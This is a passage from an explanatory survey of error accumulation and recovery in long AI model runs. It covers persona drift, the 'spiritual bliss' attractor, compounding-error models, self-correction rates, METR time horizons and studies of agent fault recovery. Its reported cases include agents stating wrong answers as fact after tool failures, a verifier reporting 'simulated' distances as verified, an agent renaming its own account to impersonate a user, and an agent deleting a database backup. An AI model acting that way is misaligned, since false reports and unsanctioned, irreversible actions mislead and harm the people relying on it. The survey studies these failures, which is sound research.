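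The movement also matches changes a reader can recognise. Another model rated each turn for traits such as flattery and agreement. Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than the other models, and its partners began to do the same. But closeness in embedding space did not always mean agreement. Two copies of Grok 4.1 could converge in style and end with similar vectors while still taking opposite sides.

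### Spiritual bliss and persona drift

Without a topic or a task, conversations between copies of a model can move much further from where they began. In 2025, Anthropic reported that two copies of Claude Opus 4, left to talk freely, tended to move from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to spiritual or purely symbolic messages. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor. Ko and Geiping report that it appeared in more than 90 percent of such conversations.

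Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, looked for the pattern in seven other models. Each model held five conversations of 60 messages with a copy of itself, starting from "Hello!" and a prompt that left it free to explore. Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite turned spiritual or symbolic before the halfway point and stayed that way. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 nano and Grok 4.3 mostly did not reach that stage. The pattern therefore occurs across developers but isn't universal, even among Claude models.

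Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified each stretch of conversation into one of six ordered phases, the last two of which count as bliss. With only these categories, it could miss other endings that the remaining models may share. All the conversations also began with the same greeting and the same kind of prompt, so they show that repeated runs end the same way, but not that runs from a wide range of starting points do.

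One explanation, which Ko and Geiping attribute to Scott Alexander, is that each copy replies in a slightly stronger version of its partner's tone. If warmth grew by 5 percent per message, it would be almost 19 times as strong after 60 messages. The ordinary opening tone would then be unstable, because small deviations from it would grow. This growth would have to stop somewhere, for example when the messages consist of little but gratitude or symbols, and small deviations might fade near the end.

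Conversations with people can also shift a model away from its usual behavior. Lu and colleagues, in *The Assistant Axis* (2026), link a model's default character, the helpful assistant, to a direction in its activations. They describe the model's position along this direction as "somewhat fragile". Deliberate prompting and some natural conversations can both move it. Ko and Geiping mention conversations in which users are vulnerable or ask the model to reflect on itself. They also cite work by Li and colleagues (2024), in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

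Persona drift is evidence against one kind of error correction. If the assistant character were a strong attractor, small departures from it would fade over the conversation, but in conversations that cause drift, they accumulate. The character may still be stable in ordinary use, where most requests prompt the model to behave like an assistant again.

### When a cluster is an attractor

Runs can end in similar texts without being drawn to an attractor. The model may have a constant style, or its instructions may keep the text from changing much, as in the rewriting loop. The text may also change too slowly to leave the cluster within 50 rounds. For the cluster to be an attractor, nearby trajectories must move toward it. The direct test is to push a run away and see whether it comes back.

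The studies of debates, rewriting and spiritual bliss did not test whether a model returns to its self-play region after being pushed away from it. Ko and Geiping came close by pairing different models, since each model pushes the other away from that region. But the partner stayed until the end, so the debates measure resistance to a continuing push, not return after the push stops. Researchers could test for return by letting Nemotron debate Haiku for ten turns, then replacing Haiku with a second copy of Nemotron and checking whether the replies move back towards Nemotron's self-play region. A control run would need to begin with a neutral summary of the same ten turns, because Haiku's words would otherwise remain in the context and keep influencing the replies.

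Lopez-Sola and colleagues unintentionally ran a partial test on the bliss conversations when they asked the models survey questions with the finished conversation still in the context. All the models except Haiku answered, so a model that had been writing spiritual messages could still give at least a short, ordinary answer to a direct question. Nobody then let the two copies resume their conversation to see whether they returned to bliss.

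Kaplanski's experiment with gpt-4o-mini, which inserted foreign text into the model's continuing monologue, is the clearest test of displacement in ordinary text. With a clipped context, most runs ended in their original cluster after a 400-token insertion. Fewer did with the full history, and a longer insertion moved still more runs away, as expected if the basin has an edge. However, some of the runs that ended in their original cluster may never have left it. The full history also keeps the foreign text in the context, so part of the difference may arise because that text continues to affect the run.

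## The arithmetic of errors and recovery over many steps

Two numbers are enough to roughly forecast whether a run of 1,000 steps will end well: how often a correct run goes wrong, and how often a run that has gone wrong recovers. The best-known calculation of this kind assumes that runs never recover, and its results are very pessimistic.

### The exponential argument

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, argues that errors doom any model that writes one token at a time. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, traces the argument to a paper LeCun wrote in 2022. LeCun repeated it in 2023 on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Suppose each step has a probability $e$ of an error from which the run can't return. The probability that the run is still correct after $n$ steps is then

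$$(1-e)^n.$$

With 99 percent accuracy per step, this falls below one half at step 69. At step 1,000 it is 0.004 percent.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the number of steps $H$ at which the success rate has fallen to $s$:

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln(1-e)}.$$

An agent that is 99 percent accurate per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a fatal error, and raising its accuracy to 99.9 percent extends that to 693 steps. An improvement that looks tiny on a short test can therefore make runs ten times as long feasible. Under the same formula, the agent that made 1,129 tool calls for an iPhone-app business would have needed 99.94 percent accuracy per call for an even chance of avoiding a fatal error.

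The algebra is correct, but it assumes that the error rate is the same at every step, that errors are independent of one another, and that no run recovers from an error.

The first two assumptions fail if tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the error rate is 0.1 percent per step on half of all tasks and 1.9 percent on the other half, so the average is still 1 percent. After 300 steps, 37 percent of runs are still correct, whereas the formula predicts 5 percent. Most runs on the hard tasks have failed by then, so the runs that are still correct are nearly all on easy tasks.

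Recovery matters even more. Large reasoning models repaired most of the errors that researchers planted in their chains of thought. If a model gets 90 percent of its answers right after 10,000 tokens of reasoning, the formula implies at most one fatal error per 95,000 tokens, so either errors are extremely rare or most of them aren't fatal.

### Letting runs recover

Miranda suggests replacing the formula with a model in which a run has two states, on track and in error. At each step, a run on track goes wrong with probability $q$, the error rate, and a run in error gets back on track with probability $r$, the recovery rate. If a share $p_t$ of runs is on track after $t$ steps, the share one step later is

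$$p_{t+1} = (1-q)\,p_t + r\,(1-p_t).$$

The share stops changing when $p_{t+1} = p_t$, which happens at

$$p^* = \frac{r}{q+r}.$$

For $q = 0.01$ and $r = 0.2$, the long-run share is 95 percent. If all runs start on track, the share after $t$ steps is

$$p_t = p^* + (1-p^*)(1-q-r)^t.$$

The distance to the long-run level shrinks by 21 percent per step, so almost none remains after 20 steps. A run is therefore as likely to be on track at step 1,000 as at step 50. With $r = 0$, the formula becomes LeCun's.

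These runs still contain nine or ten errors per 1,000 steps, because on average a run stays on track for 100 steps and then spends five in error. The probability of a 1,000-step run with no errors is still 0.004 percent, as LeCun's formula gives. The two models have different criteria for success. A solution to a math problem can still be right if it contains a slip that is later corrected, but an agent that emails a confidential file to the wrong person can't take it back.

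### Errors that cannot be undone

A third state, permanent failure, accounts for such damage. A run in error now fails permanently with probability $b$ per step, gets back on track with probability $r$, and otherwise stays in error. A mistake that the model never finds also counts as permanent failure, because it affects the final result as permanently as a deleted file does.

Let $q = 0.03$ and $b = 0.05$. Without recovery, every error eventually becomes permanent, and the long-run hazard rate (the probability of failing at the next step, given no failure so far) is 0.03. With $r = 0.45$, nine errors in ten end in recovery, since $r/(r+b) = 0.9$, so the hazard rate should be about $0.03 \times 0.1 = 0.003$.

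The exact value follows from what happens to the surviving runs. After a while, they divide between the two remaining states in a fixed proportion, and both groups shrink by the same factor, $1-h$, at each step. The hazard $h$ is then the smaller solution of

$$h^2 - (q+r+b)\,h + qb = 0.$$

If $h$ is small, it is close to $qb/(q+r+b)$. For the values above, the equation gives:

| Recovery rate $r$ | Long-run hazard per step | Steps until half the surviving runs fail |
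|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030 | 23 |
| 0.05 | 0.013 | 54 |
| 0.15 | 0.0067 | 103 |
| 0.45 | 0.0028 | 243 |

Recovery makes runs last about ten times as long here, but the share of surviving runs still falls exponentially. The forum post *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* makes the general point that if unrecoverable errors have any probability above zero, the probability of success approaches zero as time increases without limit. LeCun's formula therefore has the right shape for very long runs if $e$ is the hazard of permanent failure, which can be much lower than the rate at which the model makes mistakes.

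The equation also shows when it is worthwhile to make actions reversible, for example with backups. At $r = 0.45$, halving $b$ nearly halves the hazard. At $r = 0$, it lowers the hazard only from 0.03 to 0.025, because a model that never recovers gains little from extra time.

### When another round of review helps

Developers can try to raise the recovery rate by having a model review its own answers, but a review can also spoil answers that were right. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, describe repeated review with the two-state model. Their error correction rate, ECR, is the share of wrong answers that a review makes right, and their error introduction rate, EIR, is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. If the accuracy before the review is Acc, the change in accuracy is

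$$(1-\text{Acc})\cdot\text{ECR} - \text{Acc}\cdot\text{EIR}.$$

This is positive only if

$$\frac{\text{ECR}}{\text{EIR}} > \frac{\text{Acc}}{1-\text{Acc}}.$$

When 80 percent of answers are right, a review raises accuracy only if it corrects wrong answers at more than four times the rate at which it spoils right ones. For example, a review that corrects 15 percent of wrong answers and spoils 5 percent of right ones would fix three answers out of 100 and break four. At 60 percent accuracy, the same review would fix six and break three.

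Repeating the review moves accuracy towards ECR/(ECR + EIR), which is 75 percent in this example. So a review helps if accuracy is below this level and hurts if it is above. The calculation assumes that the rates stay constant, although errors that survive several reviews are probably harder to fix.

The condition is harder to meet for more accurate models. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) notes that the required ratio rises from 3 at 75 percent accuracy to 19 at 95 percent. It also reanalyses a result from Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after reviewing its work. Only 9 answers were wrong at first, so the review fixed at most 9 and broke between 8 and 17. Even if it had fixed all 9, breaking 10 right answers would have lowered the score.

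Stronger models may also fix a smaller share of their errors, perhaps because the ones they still make are harder. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model with 94 percent accuracy corrected 16.7 percent of its errors, while two weaker models corrected 27 and 29 percent. At that rate, the DeepSeek model's overall accuracy would fall if it changed more than about 1 percent of its right answers to wrong ones.

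Liu and Meng found results consistent with this when they tested seven models on two sets of math problems and one of yes-or-no questions. Self-correction did not lower accuracy for o3-mini, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, which each changed less than 0.5 percent of right answers to wrong ones. It did lower accuracy for others, including GPT-5. When Liu and Meng told GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer before changing anything, its error introduction rate fell from 2 percent to zero, and self-correction raised its accuracy by 0.2 points instead of lowering it by 6.2. With this instruction, the model corrected hardly any wrong answers.

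A low error introduction rate doesn't always mean that a model judges its answers well. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model reviewing its own work rejected 18 answers that were already right, or 35 percent of its correct answers. It then gave the same answer again in 15 cases and changed the other three to wrong answers. A reviewer from a different model family was more selective, with 2.3 rejections for each useful repair compared with 6.6 for self-review. Only the outside reviewer raised accuracy significantly.

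The benefit of review varies just as much among newer models. *SIRIS* (2026) asked models whether a recommendation still held despite errors in the simulation behind it, then had them review their choices. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 wrong choices and changed 10 right ones to wrong, for a gain of 12 points. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and changed 15 to wrong, for a gain of one point.

Both rates also depend on what the model reads. Reitich gave a Llama 3.2 model a weaker Mistral model's solutions to the same 500 arithmetic problems. Llama corrected 32 wrong answers but changed 114 right ones to wrong ones. When Mistral was given Llama's solutions, it corrected 263 wrong answers and changed 10 right ones to wrong ones.

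### Errors that lead to more errors

In all these models, past errors don't change the error rate. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no planning. A language model gets a dictionary that assigns numbers to five-letter words. In every turn it receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the language models they tested were almost perfect in the first turn. But when they answered without reasoning first, even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

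The accuracy of single turns also fell as runs went on. The longer context could explain this, or the model might be imitating its own earlier mistakes, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. To separate the two explanations, they edited the history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong.

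Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, so length alone barely reduced their accuracy. But their accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, and larger models were no less susceptible than small ones. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models are trained to predict likely text, and another error is a likely continuation of a history full of errors.

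In this test, the effect did not appear in Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on, which were as accurate at turn 100 with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. Their reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, and the software removed the reasoning of previous turns from the context. Reinforcement learning may also have trained them to get the task right instead of continuing the pattern. It isn't clear from the experiment which of these matters most. Asking models to recheck their totals worked less well, because this used up the context and sometimes introduced new arithmetic errors.

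Self-conditioning matters less for LeCun's argument than it seems to, because it can begin only after an error has occurred. If a single error ruins the task, the run has already failed. Sinha and colleagues count a whole task as a success only if every turn is right, so self-conditioning can't explain why their success rate falls. Self-conditioning does harm where runs could otherwise recover, because once a run is in error, the model makes new errors faster than it would from a clean history. In the two-state model, this lowers $r$.

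Self-conditioning may happen in real agents. Sinha and colleagues read the annotations of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and judged that something like it occurred in about 20 percent of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33 percent on WebShop (online shopping) and 48 percent on ALFWorld (household tasks). These judgements are subjective, and an agent that keeps repeating a failed action may just be unable to find an alternative.

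Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions reasoning models could do in one turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By LeCun's formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to one fatal error in about 9,750 additions. GPT-5 may also have made errors that it then fixed while reasoning, so its total error rate could be higher.

### Small errors that add up

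Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A model of errors in transformers*, propose that attention is always slightly wrong on long repetitive tasks. It picks up a little from many irrelevant tokens, and these contributions add up as the number of similar tokens in the context grows. The model writes a wrong token only when the total deviation passes a threshold, so an error need not begin at a particular step.

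They assume that the largest deviation in a run has $m$ independent components, each normally distributed with a standard deviation proportional to the length of the task, $c$. Independent errors would add up more slowly, in proportion to $\sqrt{c}$. Raju and Netrapalli assume faster growth because the same slightly wrong weights process every token, so the errors are correlated. The accuracy is then the probability that the deviation stays below the threshold:

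$$a = \frac{1}{\Gamma(m/2)}\;\gamma\!\left(\frac{m}{2},\, \frac{m}{2\nu c^2}\right),$$

where $\gamma$ is the incomplete gamma function and $\nu$ measures the noise. For $m = 2$, this simplifies to

$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(\nu c^2)}.$$

With $\nu = 0.0001$, the threshold model gives an accuracy of 98 percent at length 50, 63 percent at length 100 and 22 percent at length 200. An exponential curve that passes through 63 percent at length 100 would give 79 percent at length 50 and 40 percent at length 200. The threshold model therefore predicts that short tasks rarely fail and that accuracy then drops more steeply than the exponential curve.

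Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on eight tasks, including reversing lists, adding numbers and listing moves in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They used about 200,000 prompts and three reasoning models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. Their formula fitted most of the results well, while LeCun's fitted poorly. However, their formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, possibly because the model doesn't always use the same method.

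A formula with two parameters should fit better than a formula with one, so the good fit is only moderate evidence for the explanation. Slower growth, in proportion to $\sqrt{c}$, fitted about as well. Raju and Netrapalli also inferred the attention errors from the accuracy curves instead of measuring them inside the models. But the results show that a sharp drop in accuracy at some length doesn't necessarily mean that a model has lost the ability to reason. In the Tower of Hanoi task, the prompt gave the complete algorithm, and accuracy still collapsed on long sequences.

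### Time horizons and half-lives

For more realistic work, the largest body of data on success and task length comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50 percent time horizon, which is how long humans typically take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. The original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software, and the horizon had doubled about every seven months. Models usually finish tasks much faster than people, so a five-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works for five hours.

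Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents have a constant hazard per minute of human working time. The time horizon $T_{50}$ is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive element, and the success rate on a task of length $t$ is

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}.$$

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. The task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time should be 0.32 times $T_{50}$, the length at which it succeeds half the time. For 99 percent success, it should be about one seventieth of $T_{50}$. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR estimated 59 minutes at 50 percent and 15 minutes at 80 percent, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to 0.32, given the noise in the data. He concluded that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents "are not very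 good at recovering from earlier mistakes".

People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts. Their success rate was about 50 percent at 1.5 hours and still above 20 percent at 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard would give 0.4 percent. Ord's paper gives 6.25 percent, which understates the difference. Better error correction could explain this difference, but so could a mixture of more and less skilled people, as Ord points out.

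In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis of a constant hazard. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution, which adds a parameter $k$:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^k}.$$

At $k = 1$ the hazard is constant, and below 1 it falls with time. The estimates were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. The formula gives these success rates:

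| Task length | Constant hazard | $k = 0.6$ (models) | $k = 0.37$ (humans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of $T_{50}$ | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| $T_{50}$ | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times $T_{50}$ | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 8 times $T_{50}$ | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

A falling hazard helps on very long tasks but hurts reliability on short ones. With $k = 0.6$, the 99 percent horizon (the task length at which 99 percent of attempts succeed) is less than a thousandth of $T_{50}$. METR's curve, which is logistic in the logarithm of task length, fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99 percent horizon 20 times as long. According to METR (2026), measuring that horizon would take about 300 very diverse tasks at each length, far more than the suite contains.

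Newer models have much longer horizons, but the estimates are rough. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model had solved most of the suite. In November, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America (2026) reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks that require judgement. When models designed evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful.

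The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, while plausible systematic errors in the human times changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

### Recovery in the horizon data

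The hazard can appear to fall only because some tasks are harder than others, as in the example where half the tasks had an error rate of 0.1 percent and half 1.9 percent. Ord mentioned this possibility in 2025. The hazard could also fall because agents become less likely to fail as they work, perhaps by correcting their early mistakes. METR's curves can't distinguish between these explanations because they compare success across tasks of different lengths and don't record when a run went wrong.

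Later work confirms that length is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming a fixed relation between length and difficulty. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take two minutes, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. If the hazard per minute were constant, a 30-minute task would be as hard as fifteen two-minute tasks in a row.

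*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* offers an explanation that involves no accumulation of errors. It treats a task like an opponent in chess, with a rating that rises with the time the task takes people. In the simplest version, the success rate is

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1 + t/T_{50}}.$$

The 80 percent horizon is then exactly a quarter of the 50 percent horizon, which matches the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet better than the constant hazard does. One model's noisy ratio isn't enough to choose between the two explanations, but the example shows that success can fall with length simply because longer tasks require more skill.

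In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues annotated, the fault that led to the failure occurred a median of 18 percent of the way through. This fits a hazard that falls during the run. But they looked for the earliest such fault, which would tend to come early in runs with several faults even if the hazard were constant.

Ord's original conclusion that agents recover badly from their errors has a similar weakness. In the three-state model, a run that recovers from nine errors in ten soon has an almost constant hazard rate, just like a run that never recovers but makes a tenth as many errors. An exponential curve therefore can't show whether agents recover.

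Kwa and colleagues at METR attribute the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. The horizons don't show how much each contributed. When $r$ is much larger than $q$ and $b$, halving the error rate has almost the same effect on the hazard as doubling the recovery rate, and either change roughly doubles the horizon. To tell the two apart, researchers have to count errors and recoveries within the runs.

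## How often tool-using agents recover from their mistakes

When an agent makes a mistake, its environment often supplies evidence that a chain of thought lacks, such as a failed test, an error message, or a file that should have changed but didn't. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026), researchers corrupted the computation inside models, which made some tool calls malformed. Agents recovered from between 3.3 and 25.9 percent of these calls, depending on the model. Some noticed that the intended change had not happened and sent a corrected call. Others compared the call with the tool's specification and found the mismatch.

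But an action can make a mistake irreversible. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that deleted a database backup before it had finished migrating the data. A wrong belief can also outlast the step that produced it if the agent stores it in memory or passes it to other agents.

### Evidence that nobody used

One agent logged into the company's chat as an administrator. It could have searched the directory for Alex Turner, but instead it opened the user administration page, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", and then waited 81 turns for a reply.

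According to Wang and colleagues, two observations in the run contained evidence of the problem, but the agent never acted on them. Of its 98 actions, only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent. Both went through, so the agent received no error message from either.

The same pattern is common in the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied. The runs come from six multi-agent systems, in which several models with different roles share a task. The errors occurred early, and in 68 runs (72 percent), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88 percent), no agent acted on the evidence. In 41 of the 60, an agent had the evidence in its input but never mentioned it. In the other 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. For example, one verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" but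 still reported the gyms as verified.

Agents responded to trouble in 34 runs, usually with a new plan or another attempt. The best result was removing part of the faulty state, which happened in four runs. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief behind it, so the same loop came back in another form. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs, but that in 56 the agent would have repeated the fault because it was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule.

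The agents are old, and 88 of the 95 runs come from two systems, Magentic-One and CaptainAgent, in a collection published in 2025. Claude wrote the annotations. Wang and colleagues don't report how often humans agreed with them, but Claude placed the fault within one step of an earlier human label in 59 percent of the 88 runs. Some failures had a cause outside the agents. In 26 of the collection's 58 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and in 25 of those the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

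### The missing recoveries

A sample that contains only failed runs cannot give a recovery rate, even if it is newer and has better labels. Suppose 100 runs each contain one serious error, and agents repair 80 of the errors and go on to succeed. A researcher who reads only the 20 failures will find no repairs, just as they would if agents could never repair anything. Wang and colleagues recorded the earliest fault whose consequences reached the failure, so they recorded only faults that nobody had fully repaired. The finding that no response removed the faulty state is therefore almost no evidence about how often agents recover.

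Even in these runs, agents recovered from other errors. In 11 runs, the human label was on an earlier step than Claude's. That earlier step was usually a real error, which the agents repaired before a different error caused the failure.

Agents in successful runs might ignore as many warnings as agents in failed runs, so the two groups need to be compared. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 610 successful and 1,184 failed runs on 89 command-line tasks, using seven models from 2025 or earlier, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels and human annotators finalised them. In 71 percent of the successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error. Signs of error appeared in 74 percent of successful runs and 72 percent of failed ones. Where such signs appeared, agents responded to at least one before recovery became impossible in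 92 percent of the successful runs, but in only 37 percent of the failed ones.

Timing explains part of this difference. Half of the failed runs had made their decisive error by step 7 and become unrecoverable by about step 12, but the first visible sign typically came around step 16. In many failed runs, the agent therefore had little chance to respond in time. In one, GPT-5 tried to change into a repository's directory at step 2, but the command failed without printing anything. The agent then built a whole website in the wrong place before Git reported at step 23 that there was no repository. Zhao and colleagues count this run as unrecoverable from step 6, but by "unrecoverable" they mean only that the agent did not recover afterwards. The agent could presumably still have moved the files at step 23.

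### Recovery rates and their denominators

Measuring a recovery rate requires counting the errors that agents repaired as well as those they didn't. For *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, human annotators looked for the first mistake in each of 2,518 runs, mostly by models from 2025. They found a mistake in about 1,122 runs, and the agent still solved the task in 343 of those, which gives the study's recovery rate of 30.5 percent. This rate excludes another 588 runs that failed without a single identifiable mistake. Counting them as failures to recover would lower it to 20 percent.

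The definitions also keep the recovery rate low. A step counted as a mistake only if it led away from every path that could still solve the task, which may exclude slips the agent corrected at once. An agent that repaired its first mistake and then failed because of a later one did not count as recovering.

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) instead tracks each error separately. In 1,259 successful and failed runs, agents recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors (52 percent), typically within two or three steps. For example, an agent looking for flights typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar, recognised the problem one step later and reopened the airline's page three steps after that. Two language models proposed the labels, and three researchers checked every one.

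Agents recovered from 54.8 percent of errors in desktop tasks and 32.8 percent in web tasks. Some web recoveries may have been missed because the records lacked screenshots. On desktop tasks where all three models made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 43.8 percent of them and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 64.4 percent. Recovering from only some of the errors in a run did not seem to help. Agents completed 60.0 percent of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0 percent when they recovered from some and 20.6 percent when they recovered from none.

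Duan and colleagues also suggest that agents learn from their repairs. After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0 percent of later errors of the same type but 47.5 percent of other errors. However, the types of error an agent has already repaired are probably easier to repair, which would produce the same difference without learning.

In *GTAGym* (2026), which tests agents in video games, agents recovered from 179 of 565 first errors (31.7 percent) within ten decisions. The similarity to 30.5 percent is a coincidence, because *GTAGym* defined recovery as correcting the error, not completing the task. *LEAF* (2026) avoids the selection problem by sorting every robot run into clean success, success after a repair, success on a later attempt, or failure. These categories separate robots that rarely make errors from robots that repair them.

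### Noticing a mistake and hearing about it

In 38.5 percent of the runs that contained a mistake, the agent never acknowledged the first one, according to the language-model judges in *Locating Hidden Failures*. When no visible error alerted the agent, it caught its mistake in only about one run in seven.

Noticing a mistake made little difference to whether agents recovered from it. In software repair, agents recovered in 76 percent of runs whether or not they noticed the mistake. In command-line work, they recovered in 18 percent of runs if they noticed it and 16 percent if they didn't. The study attributes the gap between the two kinds of work to feedback, because software tests expose errors and confirm repairs. The tasks may also differ in difficulty, so the comparison doesn't establish that feedback is the cause.

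The study's researchers trained a small model, Scout, to find mistakes, but used it only to choose among finished runs. On Terminal-Bench, this raised success from 81.8 to 90.2 percent without any agent correcting its work, so the study did not test whether pointing out the first mistake helps an agent. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) comes closer to testing this. It restarted failed computer-use runs from earlier steps and reports gains when the restart point was well chosen. This works only if the environment can also be restored to its state at that step.

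### Faults injected into live agents

Researchers who inject a fault know which runs contain one, whether or not the run succeeds. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and set one tool call to fail. The agents gave the right answer in 45.6 percent of the 2,100 runs, ranging from 18.9 percent for Llama-3.1-8B to 67.6 percent for DeepSeek-V4. They stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 17.3 percent of runs. Claude Opus 5.5 graded the answers against known results. The table shows four of the nine types of fault.

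| Fault | Right answer | Wrong answer stated as fact | No answer or admitted failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

Incomplete data misled agents most because it looked like a normal result. One agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. When access was denied, agents had no data on which to base a false answer and usually admitted failure.

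Weak agents also fail when their tools work, so a wrong answer after a fault is not always a failed recovery. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, and found that two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3 percent of the time. Only a missing tool clearly reduced recovery below this baseline, to 39.9 percent. Timeouts, renamed parameters and corrupted values had no clear effect, perhaps because each fault occurred only once and the next call worked normally.

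Kraishan also used a language model to label whether agents detected faults, and its labels agreed with a human's in 85.9 percent of the trials that both labeled. Agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3 percent of trials and a plausible wrong value in 58.8 percent. They also reported a problem in 26.8 percent of trials without an injected fault, so some of the 58.8 percent may not be real detection. Telling agents to check every result made no difference. Some faults may be impossible to detect in time because contradicting evidence can arrive too late or never (*SSCBench*, 2026).

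Specific feedback did help. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that combined a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with code that compared the final answer with the tools' outputs. If the answer failed the check, the agent could revise it once. The share of right answers rose from 45.6 to 56.3 percent, and the share of wrong answers stated as fact fell from 17.3 to 10.8 percent. This improvement came from the harness, the system around the agent. Chen, Wang and Qu note in *The Horizon Gap* (2026) that it is still an open question how much long-task ability comes from the model and how much from the harness.

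General advice was less useful in Gupta's *AgentFaultBench* (2026). Compared with a neutral reminder, advice on recovering from tool errors changed success rates by between −8.33 and +1.06 percentage points. Revised advice helped the old GPT-4o mini, but OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Claude already completed all the recoverable cases without it. This is encouraging but limited evidence about newer models. The prompt supplied the text that the agent had to write, which made that part of the tasks easy.

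### Longer tasks and correlated errors

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks of different lengths, in 23,392 runs. Average success fell from 76.3 percent on tasks that take people up to five minutes to 52.1 percent on tasks that take two hours or more. The decline depended heavily on the type of work. A score that gives partial credit fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

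Khanal and colleagues infer that errors are positively correlated, so an agent that has gone wrong tends to stay wrong. They did not measure the correlation directly, but inferred it because some models' success rates fell faster as tasks got longer than independent errors would predict. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8 percent of short tasks. If a long task (30 minutes to two hours) were like four short ones in a row, with independent errors, the model should solve $0.758^4$, or 33 percent, of long tasks, but it solved 22.2 percent.

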